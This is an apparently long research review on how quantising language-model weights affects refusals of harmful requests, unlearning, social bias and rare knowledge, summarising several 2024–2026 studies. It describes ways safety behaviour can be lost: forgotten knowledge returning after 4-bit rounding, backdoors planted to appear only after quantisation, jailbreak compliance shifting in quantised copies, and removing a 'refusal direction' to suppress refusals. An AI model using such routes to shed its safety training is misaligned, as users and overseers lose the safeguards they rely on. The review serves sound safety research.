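Different methods tended to damage the same documents. Across 50 pairs of methods, the errors had an average correlation of 0.82. Of the documents in the worst-affected tenth under either method in a pair, 51% were in the worst tenth under both, compared with about 5% expected by chance. A document's fragility therefore depends largely on the original model and less on the rounding method.

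But the fragile documents were ordinary ones. For Llama3-70B at 3 bits, many documents that the original model predicted easily had large errors, and these errors averaged 0.67 with AWQ and 1.00 with GPTQ. Documents that were very hard for the original model to predict had average errors of 0.14 and 0.30. The worst-affected documents covered all 24 of a topic classifier's subjects, and Chang and colleagues saw nothing unusual when they read some of them.

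They also asked factual questions about famous and obscure subjects. When Mistral-12B was quantised to 3 bits, its accuracy fell by more than 10% on moderately popular subjects and fell least on the most obscure and the most famous. The smaller drop on obscure subjects doesn't show that obscure knowledge is robust, because a model that seldom answers correctly to begin with has few right answers to lose. Similarly, text that the model could barely predict before quantisation has little room to get worse. The results are evidence against a general rule that rare material suffers most, but a rare behaviour that the model performs reliably could still be fragile.

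Chang and colleagues traced much of the damage to the size of the activations passed between layers. In the fragile documents, these were unusually small in the later layers. Each layer rescales its input before using it, which left these documents with larger activations than the rest and amplified the effect of errors in the weights. The correlation between activation size in the last layer and error size averaged between −0.66 and −0.80 for the four models.

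Rounding can disturb two prompts with the same margin by different amounts, which the margin formula's examples leave out because they use one value of σ for every prompt. A refusal might be fragile because its margin is small or because the prompt amplifies the errors, and how often people make such a request doesn't determine either of these.

### Updates smaller than a rounding step

Developers often change a finished model's behaviour by training it a little more. If the extra training moves a weight by much less than a rounding step, the old and new values may round to the same number. In this example, training changes four weights by 0.008 each, and the rounding steps are still 0.00625 at 8 bits and 0.1 at 4 bits.

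| Original weight | Retrained weight | Both at 8 bits | Both at 4 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.66 | 0.652 | 0.6625, 0.65 | 0.7, 0.7 |
| −0.32 | −0.312 | −0.31875, −0.3125 | −0.3, −0.3 |
| 0.13 | 0.138 | 0.13125, 0.1375 | 0.1, 0.1 |
| 0.246 | 0.254 | 0.24375, 0.25625 | 0.2, 0.3 |

All four changes remain at 8 bits. At 4 bits, three disappear, and the last becomes more than twelve times as large because the weight crosses the rounding boundary between two values.

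Rounding error may explain a failure of unlearning, which is retraining intended to make a model forget something specific, such as the text of copyrighted books. Zhang and colleagues reported the first clear result in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024). When the unlearning method was designed to preserve the model's other abilities, models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget when run at full precision, and 83% after 4-bit quantisation. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the methods changing the weights so little that rounding makes the original and retrained models nearly the same.

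That explanation is probably incomplete. If weights fall evenly between the rounding boundaries, a change of 0.008 with a step of 0.1 moves 8% of them across a boundary. Each of those changes by 0.1 after rounding, so the average change is still 0.008. Rounding therefore turns a small change in every weight into a large change in a few. The forgotten knowledge may return because unlearning depends on many weights changing in exact proportions, which rounding disrupts, but the arithmetic doesn't establish this.

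An update survives rounding better when it is concentrated in a few weights. Suppose the rounding step is 0.1 and an update has a total squared change of 0.04. If the update is spread evenly over 10,000 weights, each moves by 0.002, and only about 200 of them round to a new value. If it is spread evenly over four weights, each moves by a full step, and rounding preserves all four changes exactly.

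Low-rank updates can survive for a similar reason. They add the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix, which restricts the change to a few patterns. Developers generally train them with larger steps than whole models, so the changes to individual weights may be large enough to withstand rounding. Rounding could still erase a low-rank update made of tiny changes. Developers can also avoid rounding the update by keeping it as a separate 16-bit adapter.

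People can also plant such effects deliberately, by training a model whose unwanted behaviour appears only after quantisation.

### Is refusal training such a small update?

Ferrara's measurements on Qwen3.6-27B suggest that quantisation does not undo ordinary refusal training as it undoes unlearning. The model refused 97.9% of direct harmful requests at 16 bits, 97.8% at 5.2 bits per weight and 98.4% at 2.8. If refusal training had changed most weights by much less than a 4-bit step, quantisation might have undone it, and 4-bit copies would then comply with many plainly harmful requests that the original refuses.

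Refusals probably withstand rounding error better than unlearning does. Unlearning methods like those above keep changes to the weights small so that the model forgets one thing and little else. Refusal training covers many kinds of request, and developers often repeat it over several stages, so it may move the weights further and widen the margins.

Rounding error could more plausibly remove a late correction. Suppose a developer discovers a jailbreak shortly before release and briefly trains the model to refuse it, keeping the weight changes small to avoid disturbing other behaviour. That refusal would be rarely used, seldom reinforced and dependent on those small changes. Its loss would not show up in the average refusal rate on ordinary harmful requests.

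None of the studies described here tested that case or compared the size of refusal-training updates with a 4-bit step. An experimenter could do both by saving a model before and after the training and rounding both copies to 4 bits. They could then count the weights that still differ and test whether the trained copy still refuses the new jailbreak.

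## Refusals in quantised models

Several studies disagree on whether quantised models still refuse harmful requests. Some found that 4-bit copies refuse much less often than the original, some found almost no change, and one found a model that refused more often after quantisation. Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers counted refusals. The rest may reflect real differences between the quantised models, since two 4-bit copies of the same model can behave differently.

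### Refusals that fell while quality scores held

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports the largest losses. Sahil Kadadekar, an independent researcher, compared 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with between 1.2 and 7.6 billion weights. The formats ranged from 16 bits down to 2 in GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp uses. The comparison also included five AWQ and six GPTQ copies at 4 bits.

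Kadadekar calls a copy a "hidden danger" if its refusal rate fell by at least 10 percentage points while its quality score fell by no more than 2 points. Nine copies met this definition, and another narrowly missed it because its quality score fell by 2.12 points.

| Model | Format | Change in quality score | Change in refusal rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
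| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral-7B | Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 |

The table shows seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ copies. The other four also refused less often, but their quality scores fell too, so an ordinary quality check might have caught them.

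Each refusal rate appears to be based on 220 prompts. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), a self-published account of the same data, lists 100 plainly harmful requests and 120 jailbreak prompts for each version of a model. Out of 220 prompts, a drop of 68.18 points is exactly 150 fewer refusals, and a drop of 11.36 points is 25 fewer. Chance cannot explain the three largest drops, but five of the ten are smaller than 18.3 points, which the report gives as the smallest change the safety tests could reliably detect. A paired comparison could probably detect smaller changes, because both versions of a model received the same prompts.

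### What the scores measured

The refusal rates in the table come from a program that searches each reply for about 15 patterns typical of refusals. Kadadekar also had a language model, Gemma 3 12B, judge the replies, and the two measures often differ. For the GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, the program found refusals in 25.5% of replies and the judge in 55.7%. For the GPTQ copy of Phi-2, the figures were 3.2% and 41.9%.

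Part of the measured loss is therefore a change of wording. Copies that lost more refusals also began their remaining refusals in more varied ways, and Banterhearts treats this variety as the mechanism behind the collapse. But a program that looks for familiar phrases will miss refusals that open differently, so the same correlation could appear in a model that still refuses as often as before. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which a model answered dangerous requests by pointing out that they were illegal and then suggesting something else, and the pattern-matching program counted no refusals.

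Wording does not explain the whole drop in refusals, though. By the judge's count, the GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B still refused 44.3 percentage points less often than the original. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, gave the same label as the first on 89.9% of 11,470 replies, and the relabelling left all ten copies in the same danger categories. No person checked the labels, so the two judges may share some errors.

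A stable quality score does not prove that the quantised copy is as capable as the original. The score is BERTScore, which Kadadekar calculated on tasks such as summarising, answering questions and writing code. It uses a language model to measure how similar a reply's words are in meaning to those of a reference answer, so a wrong answer can score well if it resembles the right one.

The large gains in quality score for Llama-3.2-1B are suspicious, because rounding a model's weights should not make it much better at ordinary tasks. Banterhearts suggests the score rose because the quantised copies wrote full answers to harmful requests instead of short refusals, but the tasks Kadadekar lists for the score do not include harmful requests. AWQ and GPTQ round weights differently but raised the score by almost the same amount, so the cause may be something else the two copies had in common.

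Software differences are one possible explanation, because Kadadekar ran the GGUF files in Ollama and used two other programs for the AWQ and GPTQ copies. For the two largest models, the baseline was an 8-bit GGUF file, so the AWQ and GPTQ copies may have differed from it in software as well as in weights. The same is probably true of the smaller models, whose 16-bit baselines belong to the GGUF series. A difference in how the programs marked the start of the model's turn, for example, could alone change how often a model refuses.

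Kadadekar also calculated the correlation between each quality measure and each safety measure across the formats of each of the six models. All 36 pairs of measures had a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others. This is close to what chance would produce. If quality and safety were unrelated, the six correlations for a pair would all have the same sign only 2 times in 64, so about 35 of the 36 pairs should have mixed signs. The result is good evidence that quality scores do not reliably track safety in these models, but poor evidence that the relationship reverses from one model to another.

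### Studies that found little change

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about AWQ. They tested nine chat models at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ. Six other models judged about 322,000 replies. At 4 bits, the success rate of harmful prompts stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the least safe model to begin with, where it rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

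They also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Raising it made the decisions of vulnerable models much less stable, even where the average success rate changed only modestly. Quantisation and a high temperature did not generally make each other's effects worse.

Prosvirnin and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to six models at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The 4-bit format, NF4, needs no calibration text. At 4 bits, the share of harmful replies was unchanged in two models and lower in the other four, by at most 2.9 percentage points. Ferrara's refusal scores for Qwen3.6-27B also stayed about the same. Kaya cites an audit of 66 quantised variants, which used a language model as judge and checked the model's judgements against human labels. The audit found that no quantisation method was consistently the safest.

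Together, these studies make it unlikely that 4-bit rounding usually destroys refusals. But they do not show that any particular copy is safe, because an unchanged average over several models can include one like SmolLM3-3B.

### One model complied more and another less

Kaya ran two tests to try to find out why such studies disagree, using three chat models small enough for a laptop: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The main 4-bit copies used round-to-nearest quantisation, and the program always picked the most likely token.

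In the forced start, the model received one of 562 harmful requests, and the program inserted the first eight tokens of a compliant reply as if the model had written them. These tokens came from a copy of the model altered so that it no longer refuses. Whether a model refuses usually depends on the first few tokens of its reply, so this setting should make any weakening of refusals easy to see. In the free start, the model received one of 400 jailbreak prompts and began its own reply.

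| Model | Change in harmful replies, forced start | Change in compliance, free start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 points | −2.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 points | −10.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 points | +3.8 points |

Only two of these changes are statistically significant. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-3B continued the harmful reply for 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0%, and Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. When Kaya began the replies to the jailbreak prompts with "Sure, here is", Llama's change almost disappeared. The 4-bit copy of Llama therefore seems to differ mainly in how it begins its replies.

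The refusal rate of Llama's quantised copy rose from 9.5% to 15.2% on 210 harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, but hardly changed on plainly worded safe requests. The copy most likely became warier of anything that looks like a jailbreak, not better at recognising harm. This comparison was exploratory, though, and the copy's behaviour changed on only 22 of the 210 prompts, 17 towards refusal and 5 away from it. Qwen3-4B's refusal rate on the same 210 requests fell by 8.6 percentage points.

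The results for Qwen3-4B also show that a small test can suggest a serious loss of safety that a larger one does not confirm. On a first set of 200 jailbreak prompts, its 4-bit copy complied 10.0 percentage points more often than the original. On the 400 new prompts, the difference was 3.8 points and no longer significant after correction for the number of tests.

### The 8-bit comparison

Kaya used 8-bit copies to estimate how much judged behaviour changes when the weights are almost unchanged. The copies' predictions on ordinary text were almost identical to the originals', but most of their forced-start replies differed in wording. The judge's label changed for 9.6% of prompts in Qwen2.5-3B, 10.1% in Llama-3.2-3B and 3.0% in Qwen3-4B. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall rates moved by only 0.7 to 1.2 points, which is compatible with no change.

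At 4 bits the share of flips roughly doubled. For Llama-3.2-3B under a forced start, 104 of 562 labels (18.5%) changed, 52 in each direction, so the overall rate stayed the same. Two randomly sampled runs of the original 16-bit model disagreed on a similar share of prompts, 18.9%. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen) reports that changing only the temperature and random seed flipped the decision for 18 to 28% of 876 harmful prompts, depending on the model.

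Counting flips is therefore a poor way to show that quantisation weakened refusals. A net shift is better evidence if it is larger than the shift in an 8-bit copy on the same prompts. Llama's drop of 10.3 points meets this condition, since its 8-bit copy dropped by only 1.3 points.

### How the human labels differed from the judge's

Kaya labelled 400 pairs of forced-start replies without seeing which copy each reply came from. Kaya's labels agreed with the judge's on an estimated 78% of replies for Qwen2.5-3B, 81% for Llama-3.2-3B and 90% for Qwen3-4B. For Qwen2.5-3B, Kaya's labels imply a 19.4-point rise in harmful replies, three times the judge's estimate.

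The disagreement probably came mainly from the length limit. Replies stopped at 128 tokens, and 85% of those from the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B reached that limit. Many opened with something like a refusal, then started to comply before being cut off. The judge tended to count a reply as harmful only if it contained the harmful content itself, while Kaya counted a reply as harmful once it had clearly begun to deliver that content.

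The figure of 19.4 points is imprecise, with an interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Kaya labelled all 101 pairs in which the judge had found only one reply harmful. By Kaya's labels, the 4-bit copy gave the only harmful reply in 34 of these pairs and the original in 9. These pairs contribute (34 − 9)/562, or 4.4 points, to the estimate. The other 15 points come from 50 randomly chosen pairs. Half of those represent the 393 pairs in which the judge found neither reply harmful, so each stands for about 16 pairs, and changing one label could move the estimate by 2.8 points. The human labels support the judge on the direction of the change but give only a rough estimate of its size.

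### Mirrored, shuffled, Gaussian and scaled errors

A 4-bit copy is the original model with a particular set of small errors added to its weights. Any errors of that size might change the model's behaviour in the same way, or the change might depend on their particular pattern. Kaya distinguished between these explanations by building 16-bit models with artificial errors.

1. Subtract the original weights from the quantised ones to get the rounding error *E*.
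2. Add *E* back to the original weights *W* and run the result as a 16-bit model. If it behaves like the real 4-bit copy, the cause is the error and not the software that handles 4-bit weights. It did, with shifts of +4.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −10.7 for Llama-3.2-3B.
3. Reverse the sign of every error, giving *W* − *E*. This mirrored model is exactly as far from the original as the real copy.
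4. Shuffle the errors among the weights in each group, which keeps their sizes and signs but breaks the link between an error and its weight.
5. Replace the errors with random numbers from a normal (Gaussian) distribution, scaled so that the sum of their squares in each row of weights stays the same.
6. Halve or double the original errors.

The second column below shows the result of applying these steps to the 4-bit errors of the four made-up weights in the first section. The other columns give Kaya's results as changes in harmful replies for Qwen2.5-3B and in jailbreak compliance for Llama-3.2-3B.

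| Errors | Example | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real 4-bit copy | +0.04, +0.02, −0.03, −0.04 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirrored | −0.04, −0.02, +0.03, +0.04 | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three versions | −0.04, +0.04, +0.02, −0.03 | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian, three versions | −0.01, +0.06, +0.02, −0.02 | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
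| Halved | +0.02, +0.01, −0.015, −0.02 | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Doubled | +0.08, +0.04, −0.06, −0.08 | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The six shuffled and Gaussian versions averaged +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B, neither clearly different from zero. This is strong evidence that disturbing the weights by this amount does not generally weaken refusals. The scaled versions fit the other explanation, since behaviour changed nearly in proportion to the error and the estimates for the mirrored versions had the opposite sign. The margin formula from the previous section gives the same pattern for small errors, because reversing every *eⱼ* reverses the change in the margin.

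Individual sets of random errors still changed Llama's behaviour. One Gaussian version made it 6.5 points more compliant and one shuffled version made it 7.3 points less compliant, and both changes were too large to be explained by chance in the choice of prompts. Each set of errors seems to cause its own shift. These shifts roughly cancel out over many sets, but a developer who releases one 4-bit copy gets only one of them.

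The pattern of errors may not fully explain the shift in Llama-3.2-3B, which may also have some tendency to refuse more under several kinds of rounding. The three shuffled versions averaged −4.8 points, nearly half the real shift. MXFP4, a 4-bit format with unevenly spaced values, made the model 16.0 points less compliant, even though MXFP4's errors were almost unrelated to those of the main format. Six random versions are too few to be sure, and neither mirrored result is significant by itself.

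### Why the same format gives different results

Kadadekar and Kaya both tested copies of Llama-3.2-3B quantised with AWQ and GPTQ. In Kadadekar's results, the AWQ copy's refusal rate was 22.7 points lower than the original's, and the GPTQ copy's was 20.9 points lower. In Kaya's results, the AWQ copy complied with jailbreaks about as often as the original, and the GPTQ copy complied 5.2 points less often.

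The two studies applied and tested methods with the same names differently. Kaya made both the AWQ and the GPTQ copy from the same 16-bit weights with one program, mlx-lm, and used its default calibration text. Kadadekar used other programs. The prompts also differed, and Kadadekar's figures come from matching phrases, while Kaya's come from a judge that assesses content. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributed. But the label "4-bit AWQ" is clearly not enough to predict what will happen to refusals.

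This table compares the formats. The second column gives the largest change in refusal rate, in either direction, according to Kadadekar's judge. In the last two columns, a positive number means more harmful or compliant replies.

| Format | Kadadekar: largest change across four to six models | Kaya: Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Kaya: Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8-bit | 2.6 | +0.7 | −1.3 |
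| Q4_K_M | 2.7 | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| Round-to-nearest, 4-bit | – | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| MXFP4 | – | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 56.8 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 51.4 | Build failed | −5.2 |
| Q2_K | 16.4 | – | – |

Refusals look steadiest in the 8-bit copies and llama.cpp's Q4_K_M. The 8-bit result is easy to explain, since the errors are about a sixteenth as large as in the 4-bit copies, but the Q4_K_M result is harder. Q4_K_M uses more bits per weight than the plain 4-bit format, about 5.0 against 4.5 in Kaya's copies, and stores some matrices more precisely. Yet Qwen2.5-3B continued harmful replies 4.1 points more often in a round-to-nearest copy with the same 5.0 bits, and 8.0 points more often in a copy that mixed 4-bit and 6-bit matrices. Neither the extra bits nor the mixture can fully explain why Q4_K_M did better.

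Some of Q4_K_M's advantage may come from how the researchers compared the formats. Kaya tried Q4_K_M only in the two cases where the main 4-bit format had produced a significant shift. Almost any other format would probably look steadier in cases chosen that way. In Kadadekar's study, the Q4_K_M copies and the baselines were all GGUF files, which avoids the possible difference in software.

Q4_K_M can also change a model's behaviour when its refusal rate stays flat. In Kaya's two cases, the judge's label changed for 15.8% and 11.5% of prompts. Kadadekar rejected one of six Q4_K_M copies after further safety checks. Q4_K_M is a sensible default for someone who must pick a 4-bit format without testing, but the evidence comes from a handful of small models.

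### The refusal direction

Part of a model's refusal behaviour has a simple internal description. A researcher can run harmful and harmless requests through the model, average the activations for each kind at one layer, and subtract:

*r* = mean activation for harmful requests − mean activation for harmless requests

The result *r* is called the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that removing this direction from a model's activations suppresses refusals, and that adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests (recounted in Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026, *Localizing Safety Alignment*).

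It would be convenient if quantised models kept their refusals whenever they kept this direction. Researchers compare the directions before and after quantisation by their cosine similarity:

cos(*r*, *r*′) = (*r* · *r*′) / (|*r*| |*r*′|)

A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction. Kadadekar found a similarity above 0.97, or an angle of less than 15 degrees, in every AWQ and GPTQ copy, including those that lost the most refusals.

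A quantised model can keep its refusal direction and still stop refusing. Suppose that the activations for harmful requests average 6 along this direction, those for harmless requests average 2, and the model refuses anything above 4. If quantisation lowers both averages by 2.5, harmful requests average 3.5 and harmless ones −0.5. The difference is still 4 and points the same way, so the cosine similarity between the original and quantised directions is 1, but the model now answers the average harmful request. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so it would stay at 1 if the difference shrank from 4 to 1.

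Kaya therefore measured how far each model's activations lay along the direction just before it began or continued its reply. This predicted behaviour only weakly. Under a forced start, the activations of the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B moved 0.80 units towards complying, as expected. But those of a copy with Gaussian errors moved 0.66 units without the copy becoming clearly more harmful, and those of the 4-bit copy moved 1.42 units under a free start, where its behaviour did not change significantly. For Llama-3.2-3B, doubling the errors produced the biggest drop in compliance but moved the activations towards complying.

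A single direction may be too simple an account of refusal. Zong and colleagues copied parts of safety-trained models into matching models without that training, and counted how many refusals transferred. Copying the feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately, transferred at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying the attention matrices. But adding more trained parts sometimes reduced refusals, so the parts do not contribute independently. Rounding error in one layer could therefore change how later layers use a refusal signal, even if the signal itself is intact. Each of these tests used only 30 harmful prompts.

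Other internal measures have done no better. Kadadekar found that the neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error in their weights as other neurons. The ratio was about the same in copies that lost refusals and in copies that did not, so it is weak evidence that quantisation affects safety behaviours in particular.

Prosvirnin and colleagues measured how well a model's activations separate dangerous requests from harmless ones that use alarming words. In the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, a random dangerous request scored higher than a random harmless one 89.5% of the time before 4-bit rounding and about 85% after. The rate of harmful replies fell slightly, from 20.4% to 18.8%. The weaker separation might matter under a stronger attack, but they did not test that.

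### Models and conversations that the tests leave out

Most of these models are small. Kadadekar's largest model has 7.6 billion weights, Kaya's has about 4 billion, and the largest in the study by Prosvirnin and colleagues has 9 billion. Larger models may be less affected by quantisation. Kaya cites work by Park, Kim and Lee (2026) in which failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models, and Ferrara's flat refusal rates came from a model with 27 billion weights.

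Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested eleven models with up to 72 billion weights in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* and found that size does not guarantee safety. They left the weights unchanged and rounded the key–value cache, which stores results that a model reuses for earlier parts of a conversation. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%, and no number of bits was safe for every model. These results are a reason to test large models with quantised weights, but they can't replace those tests because rounding the cache causes different errors from rounding the weights.

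The study has few human labels. Those in the forced-start test all come from one person, and Llama's drop of 10.3 points is based on automated judges' labels. Kadadekar also notes that the tests covered only single prompts in English. A user who slowly leads a model towards a harmful answer over twenty messages may find weaknesses that a single prompt would not expose.

*Conclusive Report 138-143*, a self-published synthesis, covers two kinds of longer attack, jailbreaks spread over several messages and prompts packed with many examples. It covers six GGUF levels and models with up to 14.8 billion weights, and describes quantisation below Q3_K_S as catastrophic for safety. It does not cover AWQ or GPTQ. The models in its tests always picked the most likely token, as in Kaya's main tests but unlike in most chat services.

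### Hidden change or selective loss?

The evidence that average scores can miss a change in refusals is much stronger than the evidence that compression damages rare refusals most. In the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B, compliance with jailbreaks fell by 10.3 points, while perplexity on the original's harmless replies rose by about 4%. With errors half as large, compliance still fell by 5.8 points, but perplexity rose by only 0.5%, which few people would notice. For Qwen2.5-3B, MXFP4 raised perplexity by 30% without changing the model's forced-start behaviour. Perplexity was therefore a poor guide to changes in behaviour in both models, although Kaya did not check whether an ordinary ability test would have been better.

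The evidence for selective loss is thin. Many of the test prompts are blatant requests for help with crimes, which developers directly train models to refuse. None of these studies sorted refusals by how often users make the request or how often training covered it. Kadadekar compared refusals with ordinary tasks on the same copies. However, BERTScore and refusal rate measure different things, so a larger change in refusal rate does not prove greater damage.

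Kaya came closest to testing unusual requests, using SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests that includes versions reworded in various ways. If quantisation mainly harmed seldom-used refusals, compliance should rise more for the reworded requests than for the plain ones. Kaya found no clear difference in any of six comparisons. In the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B, for example, compliance rose 2.9 points more for the reworded requests, with an interval from −2.1 to 8.1. The test could have missed a difference of several points, and it examined unusual wording rather than rare subjects.

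The idea that weakly held refusals are lost first has more support. Kaya, Razan and Shivam (2026) found this when they compared refusals at full precision and at 4 bits. To test the effect of rarity separately, an experimenter would need common and rare requests that the original model refuses by the same margin.

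## Honesty, bias and rare knowledge in quantised models

Quantisation hardly changes most exam-style scores. In *UniComp* (2026), three quantisation methods each kept more than 97% of two models' scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests. Narrower tests can show more damage. *ACE-Compression* (2026) reports how a Llama model with 70 billion weights did on RoleEval, which tests knowledge about particular people and characters. The model scored 0.581 at 16 bits, 0.566 with AWQ and 0.558 with GPTQ, but 0.517 in another common 4-bit format.

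Researchers have found larger changes, not all of them losses, by comparing a model's answers one at a time, letting it write freely and asking it about rare words.

### Flips in tests of social bias

*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) is the largest comparison of individual answers. It compares ten chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion weights to 50 quantised copies, with four different 4-bit copies and one 8-bit copy of each model. Its benchmark, PostTrainingBiasBench, combines about 85,000 questions from 13 datasets.

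Nine of the datasets offer fixed answers. For these, Hua and colleagues calculated the probability the model assigned to each option, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable option as its answer. The questions they used from the BBQ dataset give too little information to determine the answer. For example, a question might mention an older man and a younger one, then ask which of them is bad with computers, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. For the four open-ended datasets, a model called Llama Guard 3 classified each reply as harmful or not.

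Many answers flipped between biased and unbiased even where the overall bias score did not change significantly. This happened to 13 to 14% of answers on BBQ and on a word-association test, and to 21% on FMT10K, a set of five-turn conversations designed to draw out bias.

The 21% figure is the least certain, because it depends on Llama Guard's judgements. To check them, a graduate student labelled 400 replies from open-ended datasets other than FMT10K. Only 64% of the flips that Llama Guard had reported were real, and on some datasets the share was 40 to 55%.

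Quantisation most often changed answers that the original model was unsure about. Hua and colleagues measured uncertainty by entropy, scaled from 0 (one option has all the probability) to 1 (every option is equally likely). With two options, an entropy of 0.66 means the more likely option has a probability of about 83%. The table shows how often the chosen answer changed.

| Dataset | Entropy above 0.66 | 0.33 to 0.66 | Below 0.33 |
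| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BBQ | 21% | 12% | 6% |
| BiasLens-Choices | 18% | 6% | 0% |
| StereoSet | 11% | 2% | 1% |
| Jigsaw | 10% | 2% | 0% |

Overall, Hua and colleagues estimate that uncertain answers flip 3 to 11 times as often as confident ones, which fits the margin explanation. They also tested the link by training copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B to be more or less certain about BBQ questions before rounding the copies to 4 bits. The less certain copies flipped more answers, though Hua and colleagues note that the training may have changed other things too.

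The flips had no consistent direction. After correction for the number of tests, 11.4% of the overall bias scores changed significantly, and these were about equally likely to rise or fall. The 4-bit methods significantly changed 9 to 13% of scores, while the 8-bit method changed about 2%. Larger models were no more stable than smaller ones.

### When flips cancel out

Suppose a bias test has 1,000 questions, half about older people and half about younger people, and the original model gives a biased answer to 300 of them. Two quantised copies each change 120 answers, 60 from biased to unbiased and 60 from unbiased to biased.

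| | Biased before | Became biased | Became unbiased | Biased after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy A, older people | 150 | 30 | 30 | 150 |
| Copy A, younger people | 150 | 30 | 30 | 150 |
| Copy B, older people | 150 | 55 | 5 | 200 |
| Copy B, younger people | 150 | 5 | 55 | 100 |

Both copies have the same overall bias score as the original, 30%. Copy B is worse for older people, because its rate of biased answers about them rose from 30% to 40%. Copy A is no worse for either group, and a new question is as likely to get a biased answer as before. The answers that changed in Copy A may only be near-ties that came out differently.

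Flips that cancel out therefore show that two models differ, but not that one has lost anything. Evidence of loss requires a net shift somewhere, such as in one group or among questions that the original answered confidently. Copy A's flips could still matter to a company that had checked the original's replies to its own list of questions, because it would have to check the copy's replies too.

On the BBQ questions about men, changes towards and away from bias nearly cancelled out. Across all 50 copies, 16.1% of the answers flipped, about 8.9% towards bias and 7.2% away from it, for a net rise in bias of 1.6 percentage points.

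Individual copies changed more. Hua and colleagues highlight a rise of 18.6 points in biased answers for one group and a fall of 14.1 points for another. The two figures come from different models, so they are not an example of Copy B. The rise was for men, in a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Biased answers about women also rose in that copy, by 17.0 points, so it probably became more biased in general. The fall was for short people, in a copy of Qwen2.5-14B. The test had only 64 questions about them, so 14.1 points is a net change of nine answers.

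There is some evidence that bias falls for some groups and rises for others within one model. Across the five copies of Qwen2.5-14B, biased answers fell by an average of 10.3 points for short people and rose by an average of 11.0 points for Nigerians. But these are the most extreme of many groups, and only 40 questions were about Nigerians, so chance probably exaggerates the difference.

### Fewer answers of "unknown"

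Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, found a clearer loss when they went down to 3 bits. They asked three models with 3.8 to about 7 billion weights 12,148 BBQ questions, repeating each question five times with different random seeds. They then selected the questions on which the 16-bit model had never given the stereotyped answer. The table shows the share of these questions on which each quantised copy gave the stereotyped answer at least once.

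| Model | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% |

Chance explains little of the increase in stereotyped answers, since the 8-bit copies changed so few answers. But these questions were chosen because the original model never gave a stereotyped answer to them, so the rate could not fall. On questions where the original usually gave the stereotyped answer, the share of such answers fell from 95.8% to 70.6% at 3 bits.

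The averages over all questions avoid this problem. BBQ offers three answers, so the share for the last row follows from the other two.

| Answer | 16 bits | 3 bits | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown | 76.4% | 63.1% | −13.3 |
| The stereotyped person | 17.5% | 24.2% | +6.7 |
| The other person | 6.1% | 12.7% | +6.6 |

This is a real loss, because the 3-bit copies more often accused someone without evidence. Rath and Maliakkal argue that compressed models fall back on stereotypes learned early in training. If so, most of the extra accusations should have followed the stereotype, but only about half did. The simpler explanation that the copies guessed more often fits the averages at least as well.

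The usual BBQ bias score would miss this loss. If *s* is the share of stereotyped answers and *a* the share naming the other person, the score that Hua and colleagues use is

(*s* + *a*) · (2*s*/(*s* + *a*) − 1) = *s* − *a*

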